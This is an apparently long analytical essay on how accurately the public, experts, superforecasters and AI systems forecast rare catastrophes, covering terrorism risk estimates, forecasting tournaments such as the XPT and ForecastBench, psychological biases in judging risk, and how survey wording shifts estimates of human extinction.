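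Mueller and Stewart argue that the threat was small all along. They put an American's chance of dying in a terrorist attack in the United States at about 1 in 4 million a year over the past half-century, compared with 1 in 950,000 for drowning in a bathtub. They point out that al-Qaeda's central organization seems to have had only one or two hundred members, and that neither it nor the Islamic State had itself carried out an attack on American soil since 2001. In their view, public fear did more to increase the spending than officials did to create the fear. The spending did not reassure people, and about 40% of Americans still worried that they or a relative would become a victim.

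The low death rate since 2001 doesn't prove that the defences were unnecessary, because they may have lowered it. The half-century figure includes decades without those defences, but it comes to roughly 3,000 deaths, nearly all on one day. A risk estimate based on the record up to September 10, 2001, would have been far too low.

Evidence about plots is more useful, because if prevention explains why so few attacks occurred, investigators should have found many capable groups close to attacking. Mueller and Stewart cite a review that found only two major plots against the West after September 11 that al-Qaeda's leaders could be said to have commanded. One was an attempt to blow up an airliner with a shoe bomb in 2001, which failed on board. The other was a 2006 plan to destroy several transatlantic airliners with liquid explosives, which could have killed more than a thousand people. British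 police stopped it by making arrests. Prevention therefore mattered, but two plots are far fewer than the "dozens and dozens" of attacks that Giuliani remembered experts expecting.

The second wave of attacks was expected within months, before the government had built most of its new defences. Its absence suggests that few attackers were ready, though the war in Afghanistan and a series of arrests had already begun. Documents from Osama bin Laden's house are more ambiguous. Mueller and Stewart cite them as showing a feeble organization whose fighters dodged drones and complained about money, but the drones were part of the American effort to prevent attacks.

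Another possible reason for the lack of such attacks is that the weapons are hard to make. An article from the US National Defense University's press (NDU Press, 2018) concluded that true weapons of mass destruction were probably beyond terrorists' reach except in a few scenarios. Clancy cites research which found that the main obstacle to biological weapons was the laboratory work, whereas for nuclear terrorism it was getting the material. Guarding uranium may therefore have prevented nuclear attacks, but guarding materials may have done less to prevent biological ones. Clancy also warns that AI could make the laboratory work much easier, in which case the lack of past attacks would be a weaker guide to the future.

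Forecasters could make this dispute easier to settle by giving separate probabilities for an attack with and without a proposed defence, and for the steps that must come before an attack. Ackerman's experts did estimate such steps. Even if the police stop every attack, arrests and searches can reveal how many groups had the people, materials and equipment for one.

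## The public and experts on the same forecasting questions

The polls and expert surveys on terrorism asked about different events, so they can't show which group forecasts better. A fairer test asks both groups the same questions and scores their answers once the outcomes are known. The British study of Covid-19 did this for forecasts of four numbers from one epidemic. A few other studies have used dozens or hundreds of questions, though most of these studies covered events only months or a few years ahead.

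### The first results of the XPT

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the XPT had answers. These questions covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's 169 experts and superforecasters on them, along with a separate sample of educated members of the public. The public's accuracy was 1.82 standard deviations below that of the median participant, which would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

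Experts answering questions in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a tenth of the public's deficit, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did, as did the public in the later LEAP survey. But experts were further off on climate technology. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million and an actual figure of 0.01 million.

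Errors like this help explain why individual participants failed to beat the no-change rule or a simple rule that extended the current trend. Neither rule would predict a sudden leap in carbon capture.

The rules also benefited from events not happening. Suppose a tournament asks about ten unrelated events, each with a true chance of 5%. There is a 60% chance that none of them happens. In that case, an overconfident forecaster who called all ten impossible gets a perfect Brier score of zero, beating a well-calibrated one who said 5% each time and gets 0.0025. Someone who said 30% each time gets 0.09.

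This can explain why good forecasters lost narrowly to the no-change rule, but it does little to justify much higher estimates. Over many tournaments, a person who says 30% would do better than one who says zero only if the true chance were above 15%. If the true chance were as high as 20%, none of the events in ten such questions would happen only about 11% of the time. The no-change rule also gives every unprecedented catastrophe a chance of zero, which can't be right however well the rule does over three years.

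Less effort, rather than less knowledge, probably explains some of the public's worse performance. The tournament lasted months and, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, rewarded accuracy and persuasive argument, whereas the public just answered a survey. But people who answer ordinary polls also make little effort, and they are less educated on average than this sample was. The gap between experts and poll respondents is therefore unlikely to be smaller than the gap found here.

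The comparison is also between individuals, while the crowd view is about groups. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. If the public's median improved on its typical member by the same amount, it would still be about 0.8 standard deviations less accurate than a single typical participant.

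### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* compares the median forecasts of the public and superforecasters. In July 2024, Karger and colleagues put 200 questions to 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public recruited online. Software used data series to generate some of the questions, such as whether the number of protests in a country would rise by a certain date. The others came from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Each person answered 20 questions at first, and each question received an average of 49 answers from the public and 8 from superforecasters. The table gives Brier scores for both groups and the best AI model at the time, on forecasts of up to 180 days.

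| Forecast | Data questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public's median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |

The public's median forecast reduced the penalty by 52% compared with always answering 50%, so the public's forecasts were clearly informative. The superforecasters' median reduced it by 62%, but the public's median was more accurate than theirs on 22% of the questions.

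The public came closest to the superforecasters on the market questions, where it could see other forecasts. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that all 90 of these questions in the human survey came with a recent market price or crowd forecast. Anyone who copied that figure would have scored respectably. As of August 2026, 442 of the 527 forecasters that Dominus tested, nearly all of them AI systems, had scored significantly worse than the price they were shown.

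In *ForecastBench*, the superforecasters had nine days and could discuss the questions with each other halfway through, while members of the public had a one-hour survey. The study also had no panel of specialists, so it can't show whether the public would have come closer to specialists than to the superforecasters.

AI systems have since overtaken the public. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the public's median forecast ranked second on the leaderboard in 2024 but 22nd by October 2025. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically level with the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Dominus gives the August scores on market questions, where higher is better. The top AI system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters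 75.6, while copying the market price would have scored about 70.9.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and come from people who worked mostly alone. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the age of the human forecasts is a real weakness. Still, a more recent contest gave a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters from the website Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points a question, which is well within the range of chance. A year earlier, their lead had been 20 points.

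An AI forecaster can therefore give a better second opinion on a short-run question than a poll can. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) notes that hiring superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. He also warns that, although AI systems have proved themselves on traditional questions, researchers still need to learn how far their accuracy falls on other kinds.

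### Tetlock's experts and volunteers

Tetlock's study of experts covered a much longer period. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock became interested in the subject in the 1980s because highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. By 2003 his experts had given more than 80,000 probabilities. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same. The average expert barely beat chance, which is how a forecaster who knew nothing would do by giving each outcome a probability of one third.

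In *Expert Political Judgment*, his 2005 book on the study, Tetlock also compared specialists with experts from other fields. Experts on Canada predicted Soviet politics about as well as experts on the Soviet Union did. Both did much better than the Berkeley undergraduates, who had only a short briefing on each country. But Tetlock found no field in which people clearly outperformed crude rules, such as predicting that the latest trend would continue. Statistical models did better than both the people and the crude rules.

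The XPT produced nearly the same ranking about twenty years later. Laypeople did worst, specialists and good generalists did equally well, and simple rules did at least as well as either group. In the tournaments on social change during Covid-19, the public instead tied with the social scientists, but simple rules did well there too. For questions with a past record, these results are a reason to start from the base rate or the trend, then adjust it in light of both polls and expert opinion.

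The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers and others, showed how much lay forecasters could improve. Thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts on about 500 questions, and the project won the American intelligence community's tournament by a wide margin every year. Mellers and colleagues report that the project's best method of combining forecasts was up to 60% more accurate than the simple average of a control group. The method gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people who had been accurate or had worked hard.

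The project also made the combined forecast more extreme. Suppose several people each put the chance of an event at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, for different reasons. Together they have more evidence than any one of them, so the group should be more confident than its members. The project averaged the forecasts on a scale based on odds, then raised the result to a power estimated from data. A power of 2 would turn odds of 4 to 1 into 16 to 1, or 94%. It would also turn a 10% estimate into about 1.2%. This adjustment makes sense only if people have different evidence, so it doesn't suit respondents who have all watched the same news.

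The successful volunteers differed considerably from poll respondents. They knew more about politics than the other volunteers, did better on tests of intelligence and numeracy, and looked for evidence against their own beliefs. How often they updated their forecasts predicted their accuracy better than any other behaviour, and people who answer a pollster once have no chance to update. Superforecasters' accuracy also fell significantly when researchers rounded their probabilities to the nearest 10%, and a poll that offers only "likely" and "unlikely" loses far more detail than that rounding does.

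Who the forecasters are evidently still matters when their forecasts are combined. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.146 for superforecasters' combined forecasts and 0.195, about a third higher, for regular forecasters'. In *ForecastBench*, the public's score was about a quarter higher than the superforecasters'.

### What averaging removes

The squared error of a group's average estimate equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates, which measures how much they disagree. Suppose three people put the chance of an event at 2%, 10% and 30%, and it doesn't happen. Their squared errors (Brier scores) average 0.0335. The average of their estimates is 14%, which scores 0.0196. The gain from averaging is the difference, 0.0139, which equals the variance of the three estimates.

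If they had instead said 12%, 14% and 16%, their average would still be 14% and score 0.0196. But their individual scores would average 0.0199, so averaging their forecasts would gain them almost nothing. Their forecasts would differ so little that nearly all their error would be shared, and averaging does not remove shared error.

Disagreement doesn't guarantee that the average is close to the truth, either. If the true chance of the event was 1%, all three people in the first group guessed too high, and no weighted average of their guesses of 2%, 10% and 30% can be lower than 2%. The crowd view depends on some people guessing too low and others too high, but there is almost no room to guess too low when the true chance is so small.

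In *ForecastBench*, the public gave about six times as many answers per question as the superforecasters. If all errors had been independent and centred on the truth, the public's average would have been about as accurate as the superforecasters' even if a typical member of the public had been two and a half times as far off as a typical superforecaster. The public's median was still less accurate, so its members must have made much larger errors, shared more of them, or both.

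Adding weaker forecasters can make a group worse. In the contest that Wilson describes, the ten best AI systems almost tied with the professionals, but a team of all 274 systems lost by 12 points a question. An expert panel that added the public's answers with equal weight would run the same risk, particularly if there were a few dozen experts and a thousand poll respondents.

Large crowds can still forecast very well. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often the events happened, though there was systematic bias in some high-stakes areas. But people who use such platforms choose which questions to answer and can see how their earlier forecasts turned out, so their success supports Tetlock's view more than it supports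 trusting a cross-section of the public.

### Elections and inflation

The best evidence for trusting forecasts from a cross-section of the public comes from elections. In *Accuracy of Vote Expectation Surveys in Forecasting Elections*, Andreas Graefe (2014) collected 217 surveys from 1932 to 2012 that asked Americans who would win the presidency. In 193 of them (89%), most respondents picked the winner. In the last 100 days before the seven elections from 1988 to 2012, these expectations were more accurate than polls that asked people how they would vote, prediction markets, statistical models and experts.

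Local knowledge probably helps voters forecast elections, because they know something about how their family, neighbours and colleagues will vote, and different voters know different people. Andreas Murr's *"Wisdom of crowds"?* (2011) used British voters' expectations about their own constituencies and found that groups of voters predicted the local winner better than individuals did. But a majority vote magnifies people's tendency to be wrong as well as their tendency to be right. If 21 voters judge independently, the majority will be right about 83% of the time when each has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 17% of the time when each has a 40% chance.

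Many voters also expect their own candidate to win because they want him to, but in a closely divided country these errors tend to cancel because the two parties' supporters err in opposite directions. People who overestimate the risk of a catastrophe out of fear are not balanced by an equally large group who underestimate it out of wishful thinking. Even in elections, the errors don't always cancel. In 2016, most Americans expected Hillary Clinton to become president, and so did most professional forecasters.

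Graefe's 89% would also mean much less if the events were rare. Someone who tosses a coin to pick between two candidates is right half the time, so 89% is impressive. But if a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening in a given period, someone who always says "no" is right 98% of the time, and a crowd that was right 89% of the time would do worse.

Household inflation forecasts are a closer match to a probability question because people give a number. Ang, Bekaert and Wei (2007), in *Do Macro Variables, Asset Markets, or Surveys Forecast Inflation Better?*, found that consumers in the University of Michigan's survey predicted American inflation almost as accurately as professional forecasters. Consumers can do this without understanding monetary policy because they see prices every week and can tell within a year whether their shopping costs more than they expected.

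The public's inflation forecasts go wrong when a conspicuous price misleads everyone at once. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Is the Phillips Curve Alive and Well after All?*, attribute a rise in American households' inflation expectations between 2009 and 2011 to the rising price of oil. Drivers everywhere see the price of petrol, so surveying more of them doesn't reduce the error. News of a war or an outbreak can skew estimates of catastrophe in the same way. People can correct their inflation expectations as they see other prices on later shopping trips, but they have no such regular check on their estimates of catastrophe.

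The public gets far less feedback about catastrophes. An American aged 70 in 2026 has seen more than a dozen presidential elections as an adult and shopped thousands of times, but has never lived through a world war. Her local knowledge would help mainly in predicting how people would behave, such as whether her neighbours would accept a new vaccine. Pollsters could ask about that instead of the chance of a catastrophe, and the answers might improve experts' forecasts of pandemic deaths.

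## Why people misjudge rare catastrophes

Psychologists have found several habits of judgment that could lead most poll respondents to make the same error about rare catastrophes, and averaging their answers would not remove that error. Most of these habits lead people to exaggerate the danger, but some lead them to overlook it. Experts have many of the same habits.

### Causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, 1978) asked people who answered an advertisement in a campus newspaper how many Americans died annually from each of 40 causes. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told one group that car accidents killed 50,000 people a year. The table compares some of that group's typical estimates (geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme answers) with the official figures.

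| Cause | Deaths a year | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 |
| Floods | 205 | 863 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Emphysema | 21,730 | 3,009 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

The estimates cover far too narrow a range. Heart disease killed 369,000 times as many people as botulism, but the group estimated that it killed only 68 times as many. The group overestimated deaths from every cause that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated deaths from every cause that killed more. If people judge catastrophes in the same way, they will overestimate those that have rarely or never happened.

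People also thought sensational causes of death were more common than quiet ones. Homicide killed slightly fewer people than emphysema, but the group's estimate for homicide was almost three times its estimate for emphysema. Lichtenstein and colleagues attributed such differences partly to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Some of those examples come from newspapers. Over 184 days, the local paper reported no deaths from diabetes and almost ten times as many from homicide as from suicide, though suicide was more common.

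Warning people about this error didn't help. The researchers told 30 students that publicity and vivid memories distort such judgments and asked them to resist the influence, but these students did no better than others. In a second attempt, students tried to improve on earlier participants' wrong answers. Those who had read about the likely causes of the errors succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 52% for those who hadn't.

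The evidence that the news distorts people's sense of risk is weaker than its fame suggests, although many textbooks draw that conclusion from this research. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) analysed the original American data together with two later studies, from Germany and Switzerland, that had also measured both press coverage and people's estimates for the same causes of death. The media gave too much attention to dramatic causes in all three countries, but people ranked those causes too high only in the American data. Together, the three datasets favoured no distortion in people's rankings by about seven to one. Pachur compared only the order in which people ranked the causes, so he could have missed errors in the size of their estimates.

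The number of cases people could recall among their friends, relatives and acquaintances did predict their estimates. Such recall is a sensible guide to the risk of heart disease but useless for nuclear war, which has killed nobody most respondents know. People who relied on it alone would put the risk of nuclear war near zero. Many don't, so their estimates must come from somewhere else, probably news, films and history. Pachur's reassuring result may therefore not extend to catastrophes. Reliance on acquaintances could also help explain why people in Britain greatly underestimated the number of Covid-19 infections in April 2020, when many of them knew hardly anyone who had tested positive.

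Experts make similar errors. Christensen-Szalanski, Beck and colleagues (1983), in *Effects of expertise and experience on risk judgments*, asked 23 physicians and 93 undergraduates to judge the risks of several diseases. The physicians were much more accurate but still overestimated the risks, and both groups gave higher estimates for diseases they had encountered more often. The life insurance underwriters whom Wright and colleagues studied also underestimated how much more common some causes of death are than others. Specialists on nuclear war spend their careers reading about false alarms and crises, so they may find it unusually easy to think of ways a war could start.

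### Risks people read about and risks they live with

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people choosing between gambles multiply the value of each outcome by a "decision weight" rather than by its probability. The weight is larger than the probability when the probability is low and generally smaller otherwise, which may help explain why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. The formula that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to people's choices in 1992 gives a 1% chance of a loss a weight of about 4%.

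In prospect theory, a decision weight reflects how much a probability affects a person's choice, not how likely the person believes the event to be. A woman may know that the chance of a nuclear war this year is 1% and still pay for a shelter as if the chance were 4%. The theory therefore explains strong reactions to small risks better than it explains why someone tells a pollster that war is likely.

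The theory rests on choices in which people read the probabilities. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, found nearly the opposite when people had to discover the probabilities for themselves. One problem offered a choice between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Among students who read this description, 64% took the certain loss. Other students saw only two buttons and could press them as often as they liked before choosing, seeing one possible result each time. Only 28% of these students took the certain loss, and the rest risked the larger one.

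Across six such problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. The students typically pressed the buttons only 15 times in all, so most of them (78%) saw the rare result less often than its probability implied. In a problem where one button had a 10% chance of paying 32 points, 18 of the 25 students never saw it pay.

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, reanalysed the data and concluded that these small samples explained almost the whole effect. They also repeated the experiment with 46 students, who very accurately remembered the frequencies they had seen. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, examined more than 70,000 choices from many experiments. They also found that small samples were the main cause,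 but that some of the gap remained even when sampling error had almost disappeared.

These results suggest how the same public can overrate one threat and ignore another. Suppose a family lives beside a river that has a 1% chance of flooding each year. After thirty years, there is a 74% chance that they have never seen a flood, in which case they may not think about the danger at all. If a newspaper then prints the 1% figure next to a map of their street, they may give that small stated probability too much weight, even though the risk has not changed.

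Combining many people's judgments can correct for small samples only if those people have seen different things. If a thousand people each observe a different river for twenty years, most will see no flood, but their combined record will be close to the true rate. Everyone now alive has seen much the same history of world war, so asking more people about it adds almost no information. Most people in a crowd can also be wrong even when the average of their estimates is right, because most people's samples contain no rare events. A poll that counts how many people think an event is likely would then show less concern than the risk warrants.

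Experts who rely on their own practice can have the same problem. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. A doctor who has vaccinated 2,000 children has an 87% chance of never having seen this, so she may worry about it less than parents who have read the figure. An officer who has served twenty quiet years at a missile warning station may similarly underrate the danger of a false alarm. Historical records protect experts against this error only if the event has happened often enough to leave a record.

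Economists still disagree about why people overweight small probabilities. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, asked people to value both a 10% chance of $25 and "10% of $25 for sure". He found similar distortions in both cases, though the second involves no risk, and concluded that much of the effect comes from mistakes in handling complicated information. Banki and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity Comment*, objected that the similarity came from the 75% of participants who had failed at least part of a comprehension test. Oprea replied that their finding depended on how they analysed his data. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, thinks Oprea's results support probability weighting and that complexity helps explain it. If Oprea is even partly right, presenting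 probabilities more clearly should reduce the overweighting.

### Spelling out the scenarios

Asking separately about the ways a catastrophe could happen tends to raise the total. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in 1994 with support theory, in which a person's probability for an event depends on how much evidence she can think of for it and against it:

judged probability = support for the event ÷ (support for the event + support for the alternative)

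The theory's main assumption is that a general description brings less support to mind than a list of specific cases. Suppose "nuclear war" brings 1 unit of support to mind and "no nuclear war" brings 9, so the judged probability of nuclear war is 10%. Now suppose a questioner instead mentions a false alarm, a war over Taiwan and a terrorist attack that sets off a larger conflict. If each brings 0.6 units to mind, the total support for nuclear war is 1.8 and its judged probability rises to 17%, even though the respondent has learned nothing new about the world.

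In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students thought that 32% of American deaths had unnatural causes. Other students judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately, and their answers added up to 53%. The true share was under 10%. Splitting up natural causes in the same way raised the total from 58% to 73%, which was closer to the truth. Listing the possibilities therefore corrects people who have forgotten some of them, but it increases the error when their estimates were already too high.

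The estimates Lichtenstein and colleagues collected show some of the same inconsistency. The group told the figure for car accidents thought all diseases together killed about 81,000 Americans a year, but its estimates for cancer, heart disease and stroke alone add up to 84,000. A second group, told instead that electrocution killed 1,000 people, did not make this mistake.

Adding detail to a scenario can also make it seem more likely, although an extra condition cannot raise its probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning*, found this error among lay people and experts, including in political forecasts. In one test, one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that diplomatic relations between the Soviet Union and the United States would then break off. Another group estimated the probability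 of a break for any reason, and gave a lower figure. A detailed account of how a war might start could mislead specialists in the same way.

Superforecasters show less sign of the problem. Readers discussing *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quoted the superforecasters' median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 as 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear war and 0.01% from engineered pathogens. These add up to less than half of their 1% estimate for all causes. Medians don't have to add up, and the total covers other dangers too, but strong unpacking effects would probably have made the sum of the separate estimates exceed the total.

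### Fear and anger

Frightened people tend to see more danger, and angry people tend to see less. In Lerner and colleagues' survey after the September 11 attacks, people who had just written about what made them afraid estimated higher risks than people who had written about what made them angry. People who were already more fearful also gave higher estimates. Differences in emotion accounted for 60% to 80% of the gap between women's and men's answers.

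Lerner and colleagues had predicted this from how people experience the two emotions. Fear comes with a sense of uncertainty and lack of control, while anger usually has a culprit, and people who know whom to blame feel more certain and more able to act. Their study had no calm group for comparison, so the researchers couldn't tell how far each emotion had moved the estimates.

*The Day After*, a television drama about the aftermath of a nuclear attack, frightened millions of Americans in November 1983. Fiske reviewed the many studies of its impact and found that people thought about nuclear war more for a few weeks, some worried more, and viewers became more pessimistic about their chances of surviving one. But the film had essentially no effect on how likely they thought a nuclear war was. Availability should have raised that estimate too, because the film made a nuclear attack much easier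 to imagine. The estimate may have changed little because viewers already had a settled opinion on the subject, whereas few Americans in November 2001 had thought much about their own risk from terrorism.

People can also expect a catastrophe without being afraid. Fiske describes survivalists who thought nuclear war was relatively likely and impossible to prevent, but who reported little worry because they expected to survive it. Pollsters who asked only about worry would miss them, even though their answers about likelihood would place them among the most alarmed respondents.

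Researchers don't seem to have run the same experiment on emotion with specialists in war or disease. Routine and records may keep experts calmer, but the theory still applies to them, and an epidemiologist in the first weeks of an outbreak has good reason to be frightened.

### General pessimism

Some people expect most bad things to happen. In the late 1940s the pollster Paul Sheatsley noticed that many Americans expected both a world war and a major depression within two years, even though one might well have prevented the other. Mueller found the same link and also compared answers about war with answers to hundreds of other poll questions. People who expected war were gloomier about peace talks in Korea and Soviet willingness to compromise.

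Optimism could override people's views on policy when they judged the risk of war. Those who didn't expect war tended to oppose using the hydrogen bomb and wanted international limits on it, but also tended to think its existence made war less likely. They disliked American toughness towards the Soviet Union, yet thought it would lead to peace. In every case Mueller examined where the optimists' outlook and politics conflicted, their outlook predicted their answer better.

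Experts and superforecasters may also have a general inclination to expect catastrophe. In the XPT, people who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also gave higher ones, on average, for biological threats and nuclear war. This could be reasonable, because AI could help someone make a biological weapon, and a person who distrusts governments has grounds to worry about all three. But because the estimates are correlated, a panel's agreement across several dangers isn't several independent pieces of evidence. The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts also gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. Their accuracy is a sign of good judgment about people, but it doesn't prove that they judge catastrophic risks well.

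When the true chance of a catastrophe is very small, optimists can't underestimate it by enough to balance the pessimists, so differences in temperament push the average estimate up. Pollsters could check for this by seeing whether people who expect a nuclear war also expect something very improbable, such as the alien visit Ipsos asked about.

### In defence of lay judgment

Some of these errors are reasonable responses to poor information. Suppose a woman has a vague impression that botulism kills 10 people a year, and knows that a typical cause on the researchers' list kills about 1,000. If she trusts the two figures equally, she might sensibly guess 100, which is ten times the first and a tenth of the second. Her answer for botulism is much too high, but if she does the same for every cause, her errors will be smaller overall than if she relied on her vague impressions alone.

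This is a reason not to fault the woman, but it doesn't justify using her answer to forecast catastrophe. Pollsters ask about nuclear war and pandemics because these would be extraordinary, rather than choosing from all possible events at random. For extraordinary events, adjusting an estimate toward the typical case nearly always makes it too high.

People also do better when they have better information. Lichtenstein and colleagues gave people a similar task, judging how often common words appear in English text. The estimates followed the true ratios closely, without the narrowing found in estimates for causes of death, presumably because everyone has seen those words many thousands of times. The students in Fox and Hadar's experiment were also accurate about the outcomes they had seen, and their errors came from the ones they hadn't.

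Asking people better questions can improve their estimates even when warnings don't. Lichtenstein and colleagues cite research in which people estimated numbers more accurately by working through smaller questions. To estimate road deaths, for example, someone could estimate the population, the number of trips each person takes and the chance of dying on one trip, then multiply. In other research, asking people to try hard to think of specific examples before judging a frequency reduced the effect of availability but didn't eliminate it. Hertwig and colleagues cite a study in which doctors used disease rates well when they had learned them from their own patients, but not when they had read them as numbers.

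Since catastrophes offer so little feedback, polls of the public are likely to retain most of these errors, and expert panels some of them.

| Mechanism | Direction of error | When it matters most | Are experts affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Too high for vivid dangers, too low for quiet ones | People judge from memory, though later studies cast doubt on the effect of news | Yes: doctors gave higher estimates for diseases they had met more often |
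| Narrow range of estimates | Too high for rare events, too low for common ones | People know little about how often each event happens | Yes: underwriters did much the same as students |
| Overweighting stated probabilities | Small risks count for too much in decisions | People read a small number | Probably, since doctors made poor use of stated rates |
| Small samples | Usually too low | People rely on experience, and the event has not happened to them | Yes in principle, if they rely on their own practice instead of records |
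| Unpacking and added detail | Usually upwards | A question or story spells out how the event could happen | Professional forecasters were misled by detail, but superforecasters' extinction estimates show no clear sign of unpacking |
| Emotion | Fear raises estimates, anger lowers them | People have no settled opinion about the danger | Unknown |
| General pessimism | Too high among pessimists, too low among optimists | Evidence is thin and the question is vague | Possibly: XPT estimates rose and fell together across dangers |

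## What a survey answer about a small probability measures

The errors of judgment described so far are errors in estimates that people already have in mind. When a danger is very improbable, people may have no estimate until a pollster asks for one, and their answer may then depend mostly on how the pollster asks. The best evidence for this comes from the public survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the XPT.

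The institute asked 912 college graduates, most of them from Britain and the United States, how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. Their median answer was 5%, between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%. For extinction caused by AI, their median was 2%, again between the other two groups. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that he first wondered whether the institute could have skipped the tournament and just asked random people on the internet.

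The institute then asked the same people again in a different way. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). For each risk, respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median answer was now 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The first figure is 750,000 times lower than 5%, and the second is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

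A few wild answers can't explain the change, because these figures are medians.

### Odds or examples

The institute changed both the response format and the examples, so the results can't show how much each mattered. The respondents had also answered once before, and some may have taken the examples about lightning and presidents as a hint that their first answers were too high.

The odds format could matter even without examples. A reader commenting on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* suggested that people mostly come across odds in connection with lotteries and other long shots, and percentages in connection with things like elections, where the chances usually lie between 5% and 95%. This explanation is likelier than the effect Denes-Raj et al. found in experiments, where people thought an improbable event less likely when its probability was given as 1 in 20 than as 10 in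 200. That effect should have raised the second set of answers. If "1 in 20" feels smaller than it is, people looking for odds that feel right will choose a smaller X, which means a higher probability.

There is better evidence that the examples mattered. Karger told Rodriguez that when the institute later repeated the exercise without the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have had no idea how small the risk was, or they may have meant that it was as small as a risk could be.

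Two more groups of respondents would help separate the effects. One would see the examples but answer in percentages, and the other would fill in the X without seeing any examples. Another reader of the announcement proposed showing one group the lightning and president examples as 0.0003% and 0.00001%, and showing another group only odds between 1 in 2 and 1 in 100.

### Which answer people believed

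Neither 5% nor 1 in 15 million fits well with what else is known. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the chance of an asteroid causing human extinction is about one in a million. If he is right, 1 in 15 million is far too low for extinction from all causes, since the risk from asteroids alone is about fifteen times that.

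The graduates' answers to other questions imply much higher risks. Bridget Williams, writing with the institute, reports that their median guesses were 2500 for the year of human extinction and 9 billion for the number of people still to be born. The table shows the chance of extinction by 2100 that each guess implies, assuming that the risk is the same every year, that births continue at about 130 million a year, and that each guess marks the point by which people thought extinction was as likely as not.

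| What the graduates estimated | Median answer | Implied chance of extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people still to be born | 9 billion | Over 50% |
| Year of human extinction | 2500 | About 11% |
| Chance of extinction by 2100, as a percentage | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of extinction by 2100, as 1 in X | 1 in 15 million | 0.000007% |

The births figure is probably so low because few people know how many babies are born each year. The guesses about the year may not be midpoints. One reader of Williams's article suspected that people had just imagined an extinction and said when it might happen. But even without these two answers, the same people's estimates of the same risk differ by a factor of 750,000.

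The simplest explanation is that most respondents thought extinction by 2100 very unlikely and picked a low number on whatever scale they were given. On a scale from 0% to 100%, 5% is low, but next to a list that includes 1 in 10 million, a low answer has to be something like 1 in 15 million.

Well-informed people do this too. Karger recalled a podcast in which a journalist asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist. When the journalist asked whether that meant zero, she said no, maybe 15%.

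Examples of rare events can make estimates more accurate. Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez, his interviewer, how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. This is only one person's guess, but it shows that such examples don't always lower estimates.

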